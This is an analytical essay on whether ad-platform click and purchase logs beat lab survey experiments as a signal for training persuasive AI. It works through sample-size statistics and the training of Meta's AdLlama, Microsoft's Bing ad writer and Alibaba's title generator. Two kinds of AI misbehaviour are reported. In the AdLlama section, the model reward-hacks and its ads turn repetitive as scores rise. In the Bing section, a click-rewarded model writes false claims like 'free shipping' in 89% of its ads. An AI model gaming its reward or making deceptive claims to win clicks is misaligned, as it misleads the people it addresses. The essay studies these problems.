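# Real Clicks and Purchases Versus Laboratory Studies as a Signal for Training Persuasive AI

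## The claim and the two kinds of evidence it compares

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a research review by Jones and Bergen (2024), defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This definition includes adverts, campaign speeches and chatbots that argue for a cause, but excludes coercion.

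Two kinds of evidence show how well a message persuades. Online platforms record whether people who see it click, buy, sign up or scroll past. Researchers at universities and government institutes run laboratory studies, in which they recruit people, usually for pay, show them a message or have them talk to an AI system, and compare their answers with those of a control group. An AI developer can train a system on either kind of evidence. The claim is that the platforms' records give them a signal for training persuasive AI that no survey-based laboratory study can match. The records are far larger, and they cover people spending their own money on their own time. Whether they are a better guide to persuasion depends on exactly what is recorded in each case.

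### One ad, from impression to purchase

An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. If somebody looks up rainwear on a search engine and an umbrella shop's ad appears above the results, that is one impression. Ten people seeing the ad once each and one person seeing it ten times both count as ten impressions.

If the person taps the headline, the platform logs a click. The click counts even if the shop's website is down and the person never reaches it, according to *Click*, a Google help page for advertisers. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. With 10,000 impressions and 120 clicks, the umbrella ad has a CTR of 1.2%.

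The shop wants sales, though. Advertisers call the action they want a conversion, and they decide what counts as one. Google's *Use data to optimize your Search campaigns* mentions purchases, sign-ups and phone calls. A purchase happens on the shop's own site, perhaps days after the click, so something has to link the two. Google says that when a person clicks an ad, its ad system stores a cookie (a small file in the person's browser) with an identifier for that click. When the person pays, code that the shop has installed on its site reads the cookie and reports the sale to Google. Sometimes the cookie is unavailable, and the sale can't be linked directly to the ad.

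Suppose six of the 120 people who clicked buy an umbrella. For each impression, the platform can record the text of the ad, who saw it, and whether that person clicked and bought. A large collection of these records is an outcome log. The ad gets credit for all six sales under a rule advertisers call attribution, which assigns a sale that follows a click to the ad. But because it was raining, some of the six might have bought an umbrella from the same shop anyway. The sales that would not have happened without the ad are its incremental effect, and the platform cannot tell from these records which sales those are.

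Measuring the incremental effect requires a comparison group. Platforms can create one with an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to see version A of an ad, version B, or no ad. Apart from the ads, the groups differ only by chance, so a difference in sales too large for chance to explain must come from the ads. Medical researchers test drugs the same way.

### One participant in a laboratory study

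A laboratory study includes the random draw by design, and it usually takes place on a web page now. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant went through roughly the following steps.

A participant signs up for a fixed fee through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. She reads a statement of political opinion and rates her agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, say 40. She is then randomly assigned to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, she talks with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) instructed to persuade her of a particular position. The conversation must last at least two turns and can last up to ten; on average, these conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards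 she rates the statement again, this time at, say, 55.

Her 15-point move alone doesn't show that the conversation changed her mind, because people give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and some participants may guess what the researchers hope to see. So the researchers subtract the average final rating in the control group, whose members had no persuasive conversation, from the average final rating in the treatment group. If the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 49, the attitude effect is 9 percentage points. Adjusting for participants' initial ratings gives a steadier estimate because it accounts for how much they differed to begin with.

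Some participants in the same experiments read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants also rated a belief, talked with a model for at least three exchanges and rated the belief again, but random assignment determined who saw a warning before the conversation.

Laboratory studies can also measure behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge participants to sign real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and an email address, and only people who completed every step counted as signers. Effects on attitudes and effects on signing were unrelated, which matters a good deal for the claim. The two methods therefore differ more clearly in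 how much attention people give the message than in whether they measure real behaviour. Laboratory participants are paid to spend time with the AI, and in both papers the researchers caution that it may be hard to get people to do so outside a paid survey. The umbrella shop has only a line of text, which a stranger may just glance at.

### How a record becomes training

A language model may write many thousands of drafts during training, too many to test each one on ten thousand shoppers. Developers therefore begin with a reward model, a second model that predicts a text's score on some measure, such as the click-through rate of an ad or the change in agreement after an argument. They fit it to past records, where the true scores are known.

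The next stage is reinforcement learning, or RL. The language model writes a draft, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring drafts more likely. After many rounds, the language model produces text that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model's scores don't match what persuades people, the language model will learn those errors too.

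*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its ad-writing model using a reward model based on clicks. The researchers treat each click or non-click as human feedback, so thousands of people rate every ad without knowing it. They regard conversions, such as purchases, as the true goal, but these are so rare that the conversion rate is much noisier than the click-through rate. They therefore used the click-through rate, which can be observed quickly, as a stand-in. Laboratory data can also train a reward model. For their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief.

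### Barnes's argument, and her doubts about it

The general case for expecting AI systems to become good at persuasion is older than either project. Beth Barnes set it out in her essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which relies heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also writes on the risks of advanced AI. She argues that machine learning does best where a task is short and feedback is plentiful, and that persuasion has both properties. An attempt to persuade takes minutes or hours, and the result is visible soon after in what the person says or does. By contrast, a decision about running a company may take a year to prove good or bad, and there are few companies to practise on. Barnes argues that even a reward based on someone's opinion several days later would make for a much easier training problem than acting in the world over months. Developers would also have a good starting point,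 since a model can imitate skilled human persuaders before it is trained on any reward.

She says the feedback could come from A/B tests of ads and other short interactions, or from paid raters who talk with the system and then report their opinions. She estimates that at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 5 million hours of raters' time, enough for 30 million ten-minute chats. That is about 390 chats for every participant in the 2025 UK experiments.

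This estimate weakens the claim about platforms, at least in its absolute form. Barnes presents clicks and paid opinions as two ways to the same end, and by her figures a buyer with enough money could get large amounts of feedback without owning a platform. The step from "persuasion yields lots of feedback" to "platforms have the best feedback" comes from other sources. Jones and Bergen suggest that developers could use click-through rates to improve a model quickly, much as marketers already use A/B tests to find the best slogan, but they also list agreement in conversation as a possible signal. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, come closer to the claim. They expect personal data of the kind Facebook holds to become more useful as AI persuasion improves, putting organisations that lack it at a disadvantage, and they observe that recommendation systems often already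 optimise for conversion rate or time spent on the service.

Barnes was far from sure that any of this would produce powerful persuaders. She thought the evidence on existing methods looked mixed. Political canvassing in the US seemed to have small effects if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. The measurable effects of propaganda she found were mostly about one or two points of vote share, though from very light exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week. She also argued on evolutionary grounds that because our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, we should not expect people to change their actions in important ways after a short contact with a source they have no reason to trust. If that is right, more feedback will not help much, because there are few powerful persuasion techniques to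 find. She gave a 15% chance to highly competent persuasion arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up".

Some of this is now out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI persuasion moved surveyed opinion by ten percentage points or more, and conversations in such studies typically last minutes. That shift is larger than her reading of the canvassing evidence suggests. Her evolutionary point still partly holds, because it was about important changes in action, and people lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey.

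Barnes also raised a doubt that applies directly to laboratory studies. Asking people what they think right after a persuasion attempt is easy, but their answers make a poor reward because they capture only short-term effects and people do not always believe what they say they believe. Data on lasting changes that also affect behaviour are harder to collect in bulk. Barnes thought follow-up surveys and long-run measures of how people use a product could help. A platform would have an advantage in collecting the long-run measures, provided it follows its users for long enough and measures the right thing.

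### What "better than a laboratory" could mean

The claim that platforms outdo laboratories can mean three different things. The weakest version is that platforms can measure more accurately how much a message changed what people did. A stronger version is that platform records make a better reward for training a model to write persuasive text. The strongest is that platforms end up with systems that influence people more. Each stronger version needs something the weaker one does not supply. Accurate measurements of clicks make a poor reward if clicks are the wrong target, and a good reward achieves little if the format leaves no room to persuade anybody.

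In an invented example, a charity advertises on a platform with one-line texts. The platform runs a properly randomized A/B test on 20 million people, showing half the old text and half a new one, once each. The old text brings in 20,000 donations and the new one 22,000. That is 2 extra donors per 10,000 people, with a margin of error of about 0.4. In a laboratory study with 1,000 people per group, each text would bring in about two donors at these rates, too few to detect the difference.

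Now the laboratory tests a nine-minute conversation with an AI system. In the control group, 100 of 1,000 people donate, compared with 200 of the 1,000 who had the conversation. That is 1,000 extra donors per 10,000 people, give or take about 300. The platform's measurement is much more precise, but a model trained on its one-line ads may never gain more than a handful of donors per 10,000, because one line has limited power to persuade a stranger. The laboratory's system persuades hundreds of times as large a share of the people it reaches.

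The platform won 2,000 extra donors and the laboratory 100, but the platform did so by reaching 10 million people with the new text, and it would have had that reach without learning anything from its log. A fair test of the strongest version of the claim compares systems on the same audience with the same amount of attention. Reach still matters. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies for getting petitions signed and found rather little difference in their results. They suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage in the first place. A company that decides what appears on people's screens is well placed to deal with that, whatever the quality of its training signal.

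Anyone judging the claim, for one platform or in general, has these checks to make:

1. Count how much each observation reveals. How many clicks, purchases or survey answers does it take to tell a better message from a worse one?
2. Trace how the outcomes enter training. What did the reward model learn from, and did the trained system then do better with real people?
3. Look at what laboratories have achieved with far fewer observations.
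4. Establish whether the message caused the outcome, or whether the log credits it with things people would have done anyway.
5. Ask what the reward favours. A system trained for clicks, one trained for delayed purchases and one trained for long-run value may learn to write very different things.
6. Find out whether the action reflects a belief, and how much of the change remains after weeks or months.

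## Counting how much a click, a purchase and a survey answer reveal

A log of a billion impressions has about 13,000 rows for every participant in the 2025 UK experiments. That ratio is a poor guide to which source better distinguishes good messages from bad ones, because most rows in a click log record that somebody saw an ad and did nothing, which is very weak evidence about the ad. It is fairer to compare how many observations of each kind are needed to tell two messages apart.

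### The sample-size rule

Researchers usually plan such a comparison to two standards. If the messages are equally good, the test should declare a winner (in either direction) only 5% of the time. If one is better by some amount d, the test should detect this 80% of the time, a figure known as its power. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule of thumb for the number of observations n that each message then needs:

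n ≈ 16s²/d²

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary around their average. For a yes/no outcome such as a click, s² equals p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the outcome occurs, so the rule becomes n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d².

The 16 comes from the 5% and 80% standards. With n observations per message, the gap between the two averages varies by chance, with a standard deviation of s√(2/n), called the standard error. A gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% test. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7s²/d², which people round up to 16s²/d².

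Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the required sample, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) points out. It recommends taking d from earlier experiments or, failing that, using the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Either way, researchers have to choose a value. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the researchers planned to detect a 25% drop in a chatbot's persuasiveness and wrote of this threshold, "We have no scientific justification for this number."

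### One comparison, counted three ways

When Meta tested its ad-writing model against an older one, Jiang and colleagues found that the click-through rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. If two ad texts differ by that much, the difference d is 0.031 × 0.067, or about 0.0021, and the rule gives roughly 111,000 impressions per text.

If the advertiser compares purchases instead, each text needs about 5.7 million impressions. This assumes that 2% of the people who click go on to buy, so that 0.062% of impressions lead to a purchase, and that the better text raises purchases by the same 6.7%.

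If a laboratory compares two messages on the 0–100 agreement scale, and ratings have a standard deviation of 20 after adjustment for initial ratings, it needs about 6,400 people per message to detect a one-point difference.

| Outcome | Starting level or spread | Difference to detect | Needed per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 3.1% of impressions | 0.21 percentage points | 111,000 impressions |
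| Purchase | 0.062% of impressions | 0.0042 percentage points | 5.7 million impressions |
| Attitude rating | standard deviation of 20 | 1 point out of 100 | 6,400 people |

Clicks and purchases need nearly the same number of events, even though the table shows very different numbers of impressions for them. The 111,000 impressions would produce about 3,450 clicks, and the 5.7 million would produce about 3,560 purchases. For any rare outcome, the rule reduces to 16/r² events per message, where r is the relative gain, and the test needs enough impressions to produce that many events. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) describes first finding the number of conversions the control group must produce, then dividing by the conversion rate to get the audience size. Someone judging a platform's purchase data should therefore ask how many purchases it has per message,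 which can be close to zero even when the number of impressions is enormous.

The result depends heavily on the rates. Before Meta's test, the average advertiser in it had a click-through rate of 2.7%, but rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. At a rate of 1%, detecting the same relative gain would take about 350,000 impressions per text. The purchase comparison would need 2.3 million impressions if 5% of clickers bought rather than 2%, and 23 million if only 0.5% did. The Facebook paper assumes a conversion rate of 5%, but this is the share of the whole audience that converts over a full study, which is much higher than the share of impressions that lead to a conversion.

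The laboratory figure is better supported, because the spread of attitude ratings is easy to find. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a persuasive chatbot and varied what they told people about it beforehand. Ratings after the conversation had a standard deviation of 27.1. When planning the study, they assumed that people's earlier ratings would account for 45% of the variance, which would leave a standard deviation of about 20. The margin of error on their main comparison implies a similar figure, 19.5. Asking one extra question at the start of the survey therefore reduces the sample needed to detect a one-point difference from about 11,700 people per message to roughly 6,100. A platform can make the same kind of adjustment using a user's past behaviour, but past clicks predict the next click much less well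 than an opinion given ten minutes ago predicts the next rating.

### What the three numbers do not compare

By these figures, one attitude rating gives as much information as about 17 impressions when the platform counts clicks, and about 900 when it counts purchases. These ratios hold only for the differences in the table, which do not represent equal amounts of persuasion.

A 6.7% relative gain means two more people per thousand clicking a headline, but only four more per hundred thousand making a purchase. A one-point rise in average agreement could mean that everyone moved by one point or that one person in fifty moved by fifty, and in either case they may not have acted on it. These measures cannot be converted into one another. A text that gets 6.7% more clicks may not bring 6.7% more purchases, since the extra clickers may only have been curious.

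Assuming a difference of one point also makes the laboratory look worse than it often is. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the UK experiments, a model told to argue with facts and evidence moved people 2.3 points further than a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,200 people per version, which makes each rating as informative as about 90 impressions measured by clicks. The comparison depends on how far the candidate messages really differ on each measure.

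### Rows that repeat each other

The sample-size rule assumes that observations are independent, but impressions are often not independent. If one person ignores an ad ten times, the log has ten more rows, but the first row already contains most of the information.

Zhou and colleagues, who work at Apple, give an illustrative example in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and measures the share of sessions that end in a conversion. The ordinary rule gives a requirement of 1,440 sessions per version, but this rises to about 3,990 after accounting for the similarity between sessions by the same user. In Apple's own tests, an experiment planned for one week needed four for the same reason. The 111,000 impressions in the worked example are therefore a minimum, and the true requirement depends on how often the same people see the ad.

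Meta's own ten-week test covered about 640,000 ad variations but yielded a modest amount of information. Meta assigned whole advertisers to one model or the other, so the effective sample size is closer to the 34,849 advertisers than to the number of impressions. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a gain of between about 0.7% and 13%. Click counts in their data also varied about eight times as much as independent clicks would. Much of that variation comes from differences between advertisers, which would cancel out in a comparison of two texts for the same ad.

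### When the worse text wins

An advertiser choosing between two texts can wait for 111,000 impressions of each, but a developer training a reward model usually can't, because the model needs examples of very many texts and most ads don't run that long. Jiang and colleagues accepted any text with at least 2,000 impressions. They paired texts from the same ad and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as better.

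At 2,000 impressions, that label is often wrong. In the worked example, the weaker text should get about 62 clicks and the stronger about 66, but chance alone moves the gap by about 11 clicks in either direction. The better text therefore comes out ahead only about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Getting the order right 90% of the time would take about 24,000 impressions per text. At 111,000, the better text is ahead more than 99% of the time. The 80% in the sample-size rule is a stricter standard because it requires a lead too large to attribute to chance.

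Purchases are a much weaker signal than clicks. With 2,000 impressions, each text produces one or two sales on average. The texts tie more than a quarter of the time, and if a coin toss settles the ties, the better text wins about 52% of comparisons, so a single label is almost useless on its own.

Laboratory labels have the same weakness, and it is more severe in studies of conversations, because each conversation is a different text with only one rating. If the true effects of two conversations differ by five points, the better one gets the higher rating about 57% of the time. Two ad texts with 2,000 impressions each are easier to rank than two such conversations, even though a single rating carries more information than a single impression.

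Noisy labels also limit how high a reward model can score on a test. Meta's reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate in about 57% of pairs it had not seen in training, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If every pair resembled the one in the worked example, a perfect model would score only 65%, because the labels would be wrong in the remaining cases. A score of 57% would then correspond to picking the truly better text about 73% of the time. The real pairs surely varied, with some texts differing by far more than 6.7% and some having many more than 2,000 impressions, so nobody can work out the true accuracy from the 57% alone. But a low score against noisy labels doesn't prove that the model learned little.

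### Borrowing from clicks to predict purchases

Shopping sites rank products by how likely people are to buy them, so they have worked for years on the shortage of purchase data. *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (2021) mentions a system at Yahoo as early as 2014, and attributes interest in the problem to purchases from ads being rare and data on them being expensive to collect.

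The usual remedy is to train one system to predict both whether a person who sees an item will click and whether a person who clicks will buy. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of a purchase. Both predictions use the same internal description of users and products, so the system can learn most of that description from clicks. *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) puts the amount of training data for clicks at ten to a hundred times the amount for purchases.

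This works to the extent that clicking and buying depend on the same things. If a text attracts clicks with a promise that the product doesn't keep, the click data will teach the system that the text is good, and only purchases can correct it. The system therefore still needs enough purchases to learn where the two differ. This problem is still open. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) addresses both scarce and delayed purchases, since someone who will buy later looks exactly like someone who never will.

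### Many messages or many responses

Suppose a developer has 220,000 impressions to use. They could show a single pair of texts and learn almost for certain which is better, or test 55 pairs with 2,000 impressions per text, which at the rates above gives about 35 correct labels and 20 wrong ones.

The single pair is the better use of the money for an advertiser who has to pick one of two texts, but the 55 pairs are probably better for training a model. Two texts differ in many ways. One may be shorter, mention a price and open with a question, and the result for that pair doesn't show which of these helped. A model learns what works when the same feature succeeds across many texts that otherwise have little in common.

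A reward model can learn from labels with so many random errors that they are useless individually, provided there are enough of them. Imagine 10,000 pairs of texts in which only one text mentions a price, and suppose that mentioning it raises clicks by 6.7%. With 2,000 impressions per text, the text with the price will get more clicks in about 6,450 pairs. If prices made no difference, that count would nearly always fall between 4,900 and 5,100. The effect is clear even though more than a third of the labels are wrong. It would even show up in purchases, where the count would be about 5,200.

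The volume of data is the strongest part of the case for platforms. Meta had about 5.5 million texts written by people, each with 2,000 impressions or more, which makes at least 11 billion impressions. Even if it takes 900 impressions to match the information in one attitude rating, the rate for purchases, those impressions would be worth about 12 million ratings. The reward model from the UK experiments was trained on 56,283 conversations. For the laboratory data to be equally informative, the number of impressions needed to match one rating would have to be more than 200 times higher.

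Few companies have data on that scale. An advertiser with 10 million impressions a year has the equivalent of about 570,000 ratings if it learns from clicks, but only about 11,000 if it learns from purchases. A research group with an ordinary grant could collect 11,000 ratings. Claims about "platforms" that hold for Meta's click data may therefore not hold for a mid-sized shop's sales data.

Volume also helps in studying small groups. If one user in 200 has just moved house, a company that wants to know which text works on those people needs about 22 million impressions per text to get 111,000 from them. A large platform has that many, but a laboratory would have to screen 1.28 million people to find 6,400 who had just moved.

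The volume of impressions on a platform also makes small effects detectable. Detecting a text that raises clicks by 1% takes about 5 million impressions. Over a billion impressions, that text would add about 310,000 clicks, so a platform has good reason to look for it. Detecting the laboratory equivalent, a shift of a tenth of a point on the attitude scale, would take 640,000 people per message.

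### What a laboratory can afford

Persuasion experiments are usually much smaller than that. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, planned for 325 people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calculated that it needed 731 people across five groups. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) planned for 450 in each of four groups, and the study of perceived bias aimed for 500 per group, about the same as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

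Rearranging the rule shows that the smallest difference a study can reliably detect with n people per group is 4s/√n. These studies use various scales, but on a 0–100 rating with a standard deviation of 20, the smallest study could detect a difference of about nine points, the one with five groups about seven, and the others a little under four. That is enough to establish whether a chatbot persuades people at all, since conversations often move opinion by ten points or so. It was also enough for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr to find that telling people about the chatbot's persuasive purpose cut its effect by 6.8 points. But the studies are far too small to rank a hundred drafts that differ by a point or less.

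Larger studies can detect smaller effects. The UK experiments found that tailoring the conversation to the individual added 0.43 points on average. By the rule, detecting an effect that small takes about 35,000 conversations with tailoring and 35,000 without. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour, and the persuasive conversations about political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes. That is £2.80 per participant for the conversation alone, before the survey questions and any fees to the recruitment site. At that rate, detecting a one-point difference between two versions, with 6,400 people each, would cost about £36,000. Detecting a two-point difference would cost about £9,000, and detecting a tenth of a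 point about £3.6 million. A platform, by contrast, collects its impressions from ads that other companies pay it to show.

The supply of participants also limits laboratory studies, so even a laboratory with a much larger budget would eventually run out of new people to ask. The same researchers recruited as many people as their budget, their schedule and the pool of available participants on Prolific allowed. They collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, many of whom took part several times.

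### Errors that more data will not remove

Everything so far concerns random error, which averages out as observations accumulate. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error. Systematic errors, which push the result in the same direction every time, do not shrink as the log grows.

Suppose the two ad texts are equally good, but the platform happens to show text B to people who are 6.7% more likely to click on anything. All the numbers from the worked example still apply, but they now give the probability of wrongly favoring B. With 2,000 impressions each, B looks better about 65% of the time. With 111,000, there is an 80% chance that the test will favor B, and with a million it is practically certain. A reward model trained on many such pairs will learn to reward whatever distinguishes B, and more data will increase its confidence without correcting the error.

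The shopping-site models have this kind of problem. A model that predicts purchases after a click learns only from people who clicked, but the site uses it to rank items for everybody. People who click on an item differ from people who don't, so the predictions can be wrong for most of the audience. *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (2018) rightly treats this separately from the shortage of purchases. The researchers had 8.9 billion records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and more of the same kind would not have helped. They designed the model to learn from every impression, whether or not anybody clicked.

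Laboratory studies have systematic errors too. If paid participants read more carefully than people at home, the resulting error will be as large in a study of 77,000 people as in a study of 700, even though the larger study will have a narrower margin of error.

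## Training a model on recorded clicks

The best-documented language model trained on clicks is AdLlama, the Meta ad-writing model from the earlier examples. It powers a tool called Text Generation, which suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

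The tool launched in November 2023 with a model trained only to imitate examples of rewritten ads. Meta built it from Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A larger language model had produced the examples by following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "pose as a question". Meta trained a second version on these examples and others written by human contractors, then trained that version further on clicks to produce AdLlama.

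### Turning ad records into pairs

Click-through rates depend on the type of business, the picture and the audience as well as the wording. Restaurants and estate agents, for example, attract clicks at very different rates, so a model trained on raw click-through rates could do well just by recognising restaurants. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from an older Meta tool that lets advertisers submit several human-written texts for one ad. Within each set, the picture, title and targeting settings are the same, and only the body text differs.

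Besides the minimum of 2,000 impressions, they required texts to be in English and 100 to 1,000 characters long. That left 5.5 million texts and about 7 million pairs. There are more pairs than texts because an ad with five texts yields ten pairs. Meta's delivery system may show texts with identical settings to different audiences, so a text's higher click-through rate may sometimes be due to who saw it rather than its wording.

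The researchers also tried the simpler method of predicting each text's click-through rate directly. The resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts, which is the ability needed to choose between drafts of the same ad.

### The reward model

AdLlama's reward model reads a prompt x and an ad text y and returns a single score, r(x, y). To fit the scores to the pairs, Jiang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives the probability that text y₁ beats text y₂:

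P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between the scores counts, so anything that raises clicks equally for both texts, such as an appetising picture, cancels out.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave the winning text. Suppose the better text in a certain kind of pair wins 65% of the time, as in the earlier example with 2,000 impressions per text. If the reward model gives that text a lead of 3, the average penalty is 1.10, because the penalty exceeds 3 in each of the 35% of cases where the other text wins. With no lead, the average penalty is 0.69. The lowest possible average, 0.65,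 comes with a lead of 0.62, which corresponds to a 65% chance of winning. Random errors in the labels therefore shrink the gaps between scores but don't reverse their order.

The reward model ranked only about 57% of new pairs correctly, partly because the labels were noisy. A signal this weak can still train a language model because training averages over many drafts, but the language model can exploit the reward model's frequent errors.

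The scores also predict clicks, which Meta uses as a proxy for conversions, which are rarer. The largest published example of training on ad outcomes therefore used clicks rather than purchases.

### Reinforcement learning and where it went wrong

The last stage is reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the language model to raise the average value of:

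reward score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting point by comparing the probability that the trained model gives to a text with the probability that the starting model gave it. If the starting model would have written a text once in a million attempts and the trained model writes it once in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, and the drift for that text is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. With β set at 0.05, for example, that drift lowers the score by about 0.35. The average drift over everything the trained model writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write texts that are too long.

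Despite these penalties, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, even as the reward score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Training a language model to get high scores moves it towards good texts, but also towards texts that the reward model scores too highly.

Some of this happens even when the errors are random. Suppose the true quality of drafts and the reward model's errors vary by the same amount and are unrelated. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of a thousand drafts, only about half of its apparent advantage over the average draft will be real. The problem is likely to be worse in practice, because the language model can produce texts unlike any in the records, and no data has corrected the reward model's scores for those texts.

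Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by stopping training early. To decide when to stop, they tracked the scores of a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and had people compare a small number of texts. The second model can reveal errors caused by the particular pairs used to train the first. But both were trained on Facebook clicks, so they share any error that affects the click data as a whole. Only the human comparisons provided a check from outside that data, so even with billions of impressions, the project still relied on a few people's opinions to decide when to stop.

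### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen US advertisers and the imitation model to another 17,632. AdLlama produced a 6.7% relative gain in click-through rate (p = 0.0296). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

The 6.7% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for each advertiser's past click-through rate, industry, budget and other characteristics. Dividing all clicks by all impressions gives 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, a relative gain of about 13%. Both methods show a gain, but its size is uncertain.

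Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, although they created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations could also have contributed to the main result, because a delivery system with more versions to choose from may find a better one even if the average text is no better. But the comparison includes ads from advertisers who ignored the AI's suggestions, which would make the effect of the wording look smaller than it is.

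The choice of control group is the most important limitation for the claim about platforms. Both groups had an AI writing tool, so the test measures what training on clicks adds to imitation. Testing the claim would require comparing AdLlama with a model trained on the judgments of paid participants, which the test didn't do. *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning* (Nikulkov, 2025), a conference talk by one of AdLlama's developers, describes the approach as especially powerful when a company combines it with in-house data. That is plausible, but the Facebook test had no group that could confirm it.

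### When every ad is "free"

AdLlama learned offline, from a fixed set of records about texts that people had written. No user reacted to the model's own texts until the test. In online learning, users see the model's texts during training, and the model keeps learning from their reactions.

Microsoft used the offline approach some years earlier for its search engine, Bing. In *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a model learning from live users would show them many bad ads and might drive them away. They instead trained a click predictor on about 207 million records of human-written ads and used its predictions as part of the reward for the ad-writing model.

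Microsoft's predictor scored a clicked ad above an unclicked one about 83% of the time. Its task was easier than the one on which AdLlama's predictor reached 57%, because it compared ads for different products in different positions on the page, while AdLlama's compared two texts for the same ad.

The Microsoft researchers expected a model rewarded for clicks to make attractive but false claims, so they added a penalty for phrases such as "free shipping" or "official site" when these appeared neither on the advertiser's web page nor in the original ad. They also trained a version without the penalty. In the setting where the model saw the user's search query, that version raised the predicted click rate to 0.56, compared with 0.37 for human-written ads, and 89% of its ads broke the rules. Almost every ad contained words like "official" or "free". With the penalty, the predicted rate was 0.42,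 and 4% of ads broke the rules. (These rates are far higher than real ones because the researchers had removed most of the unclicked ads from the training data.)

False promises are a different problem from the repetitive text that AdLlama produced after too much training. The reward model scored the repetitive text highly, but readers probably wouldn't have clicked on it more. An ad that falsely promises free shipping might really get more clicks. In that case the reward model's prediction is accurate and the problem is using clicks as the reward, so more click data would only reinforce the false promises.

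In a live test, Wang and colleagues' system increased clicks per results page by 1.3% and revenue by 1.7% over the stronger of two earlier systems. Those figures are for the version with the penalty, so they don't show how the dishonest version would have done.

### Trying out the model's own texts

Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, collected clicks on texts that a model had written. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which writes product titles for ads on a shopping site and uses a model about the same size as AdLlama.

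In their first attempt, they had a model write several titles per product, showed them to shoppers alongside the human-written title, and trained on 50,000 pairs from the results. The trained model's titles beat the human ones for only 42% of products. The researchers blamed products with few page views, whose results were mostly chance. To check, they trained separate models on products with different numbers of views and tested them all on pairs with many views. The model trained on products with at most 100 views ranked 52.3% of the pairs correctly, little better than guessing, while the one trained on products with more than 500 views ranked 57.6% correctly.

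For the second attempt, the researchers improved the titles and the labels. They gave the model successful titles to imitate, using five different ones for each of 200,000 products, which produced a million varied candidates. They tested these for two weeks on 5% of the site's traffic and simultaneously ran a duplicate test on another 5%. They then paired each candidate that beat the human title with that title. In training, a pair counted half as much if the candidate didn't also win in the duplicate test. Pairs with larger gains in clicks counted more.

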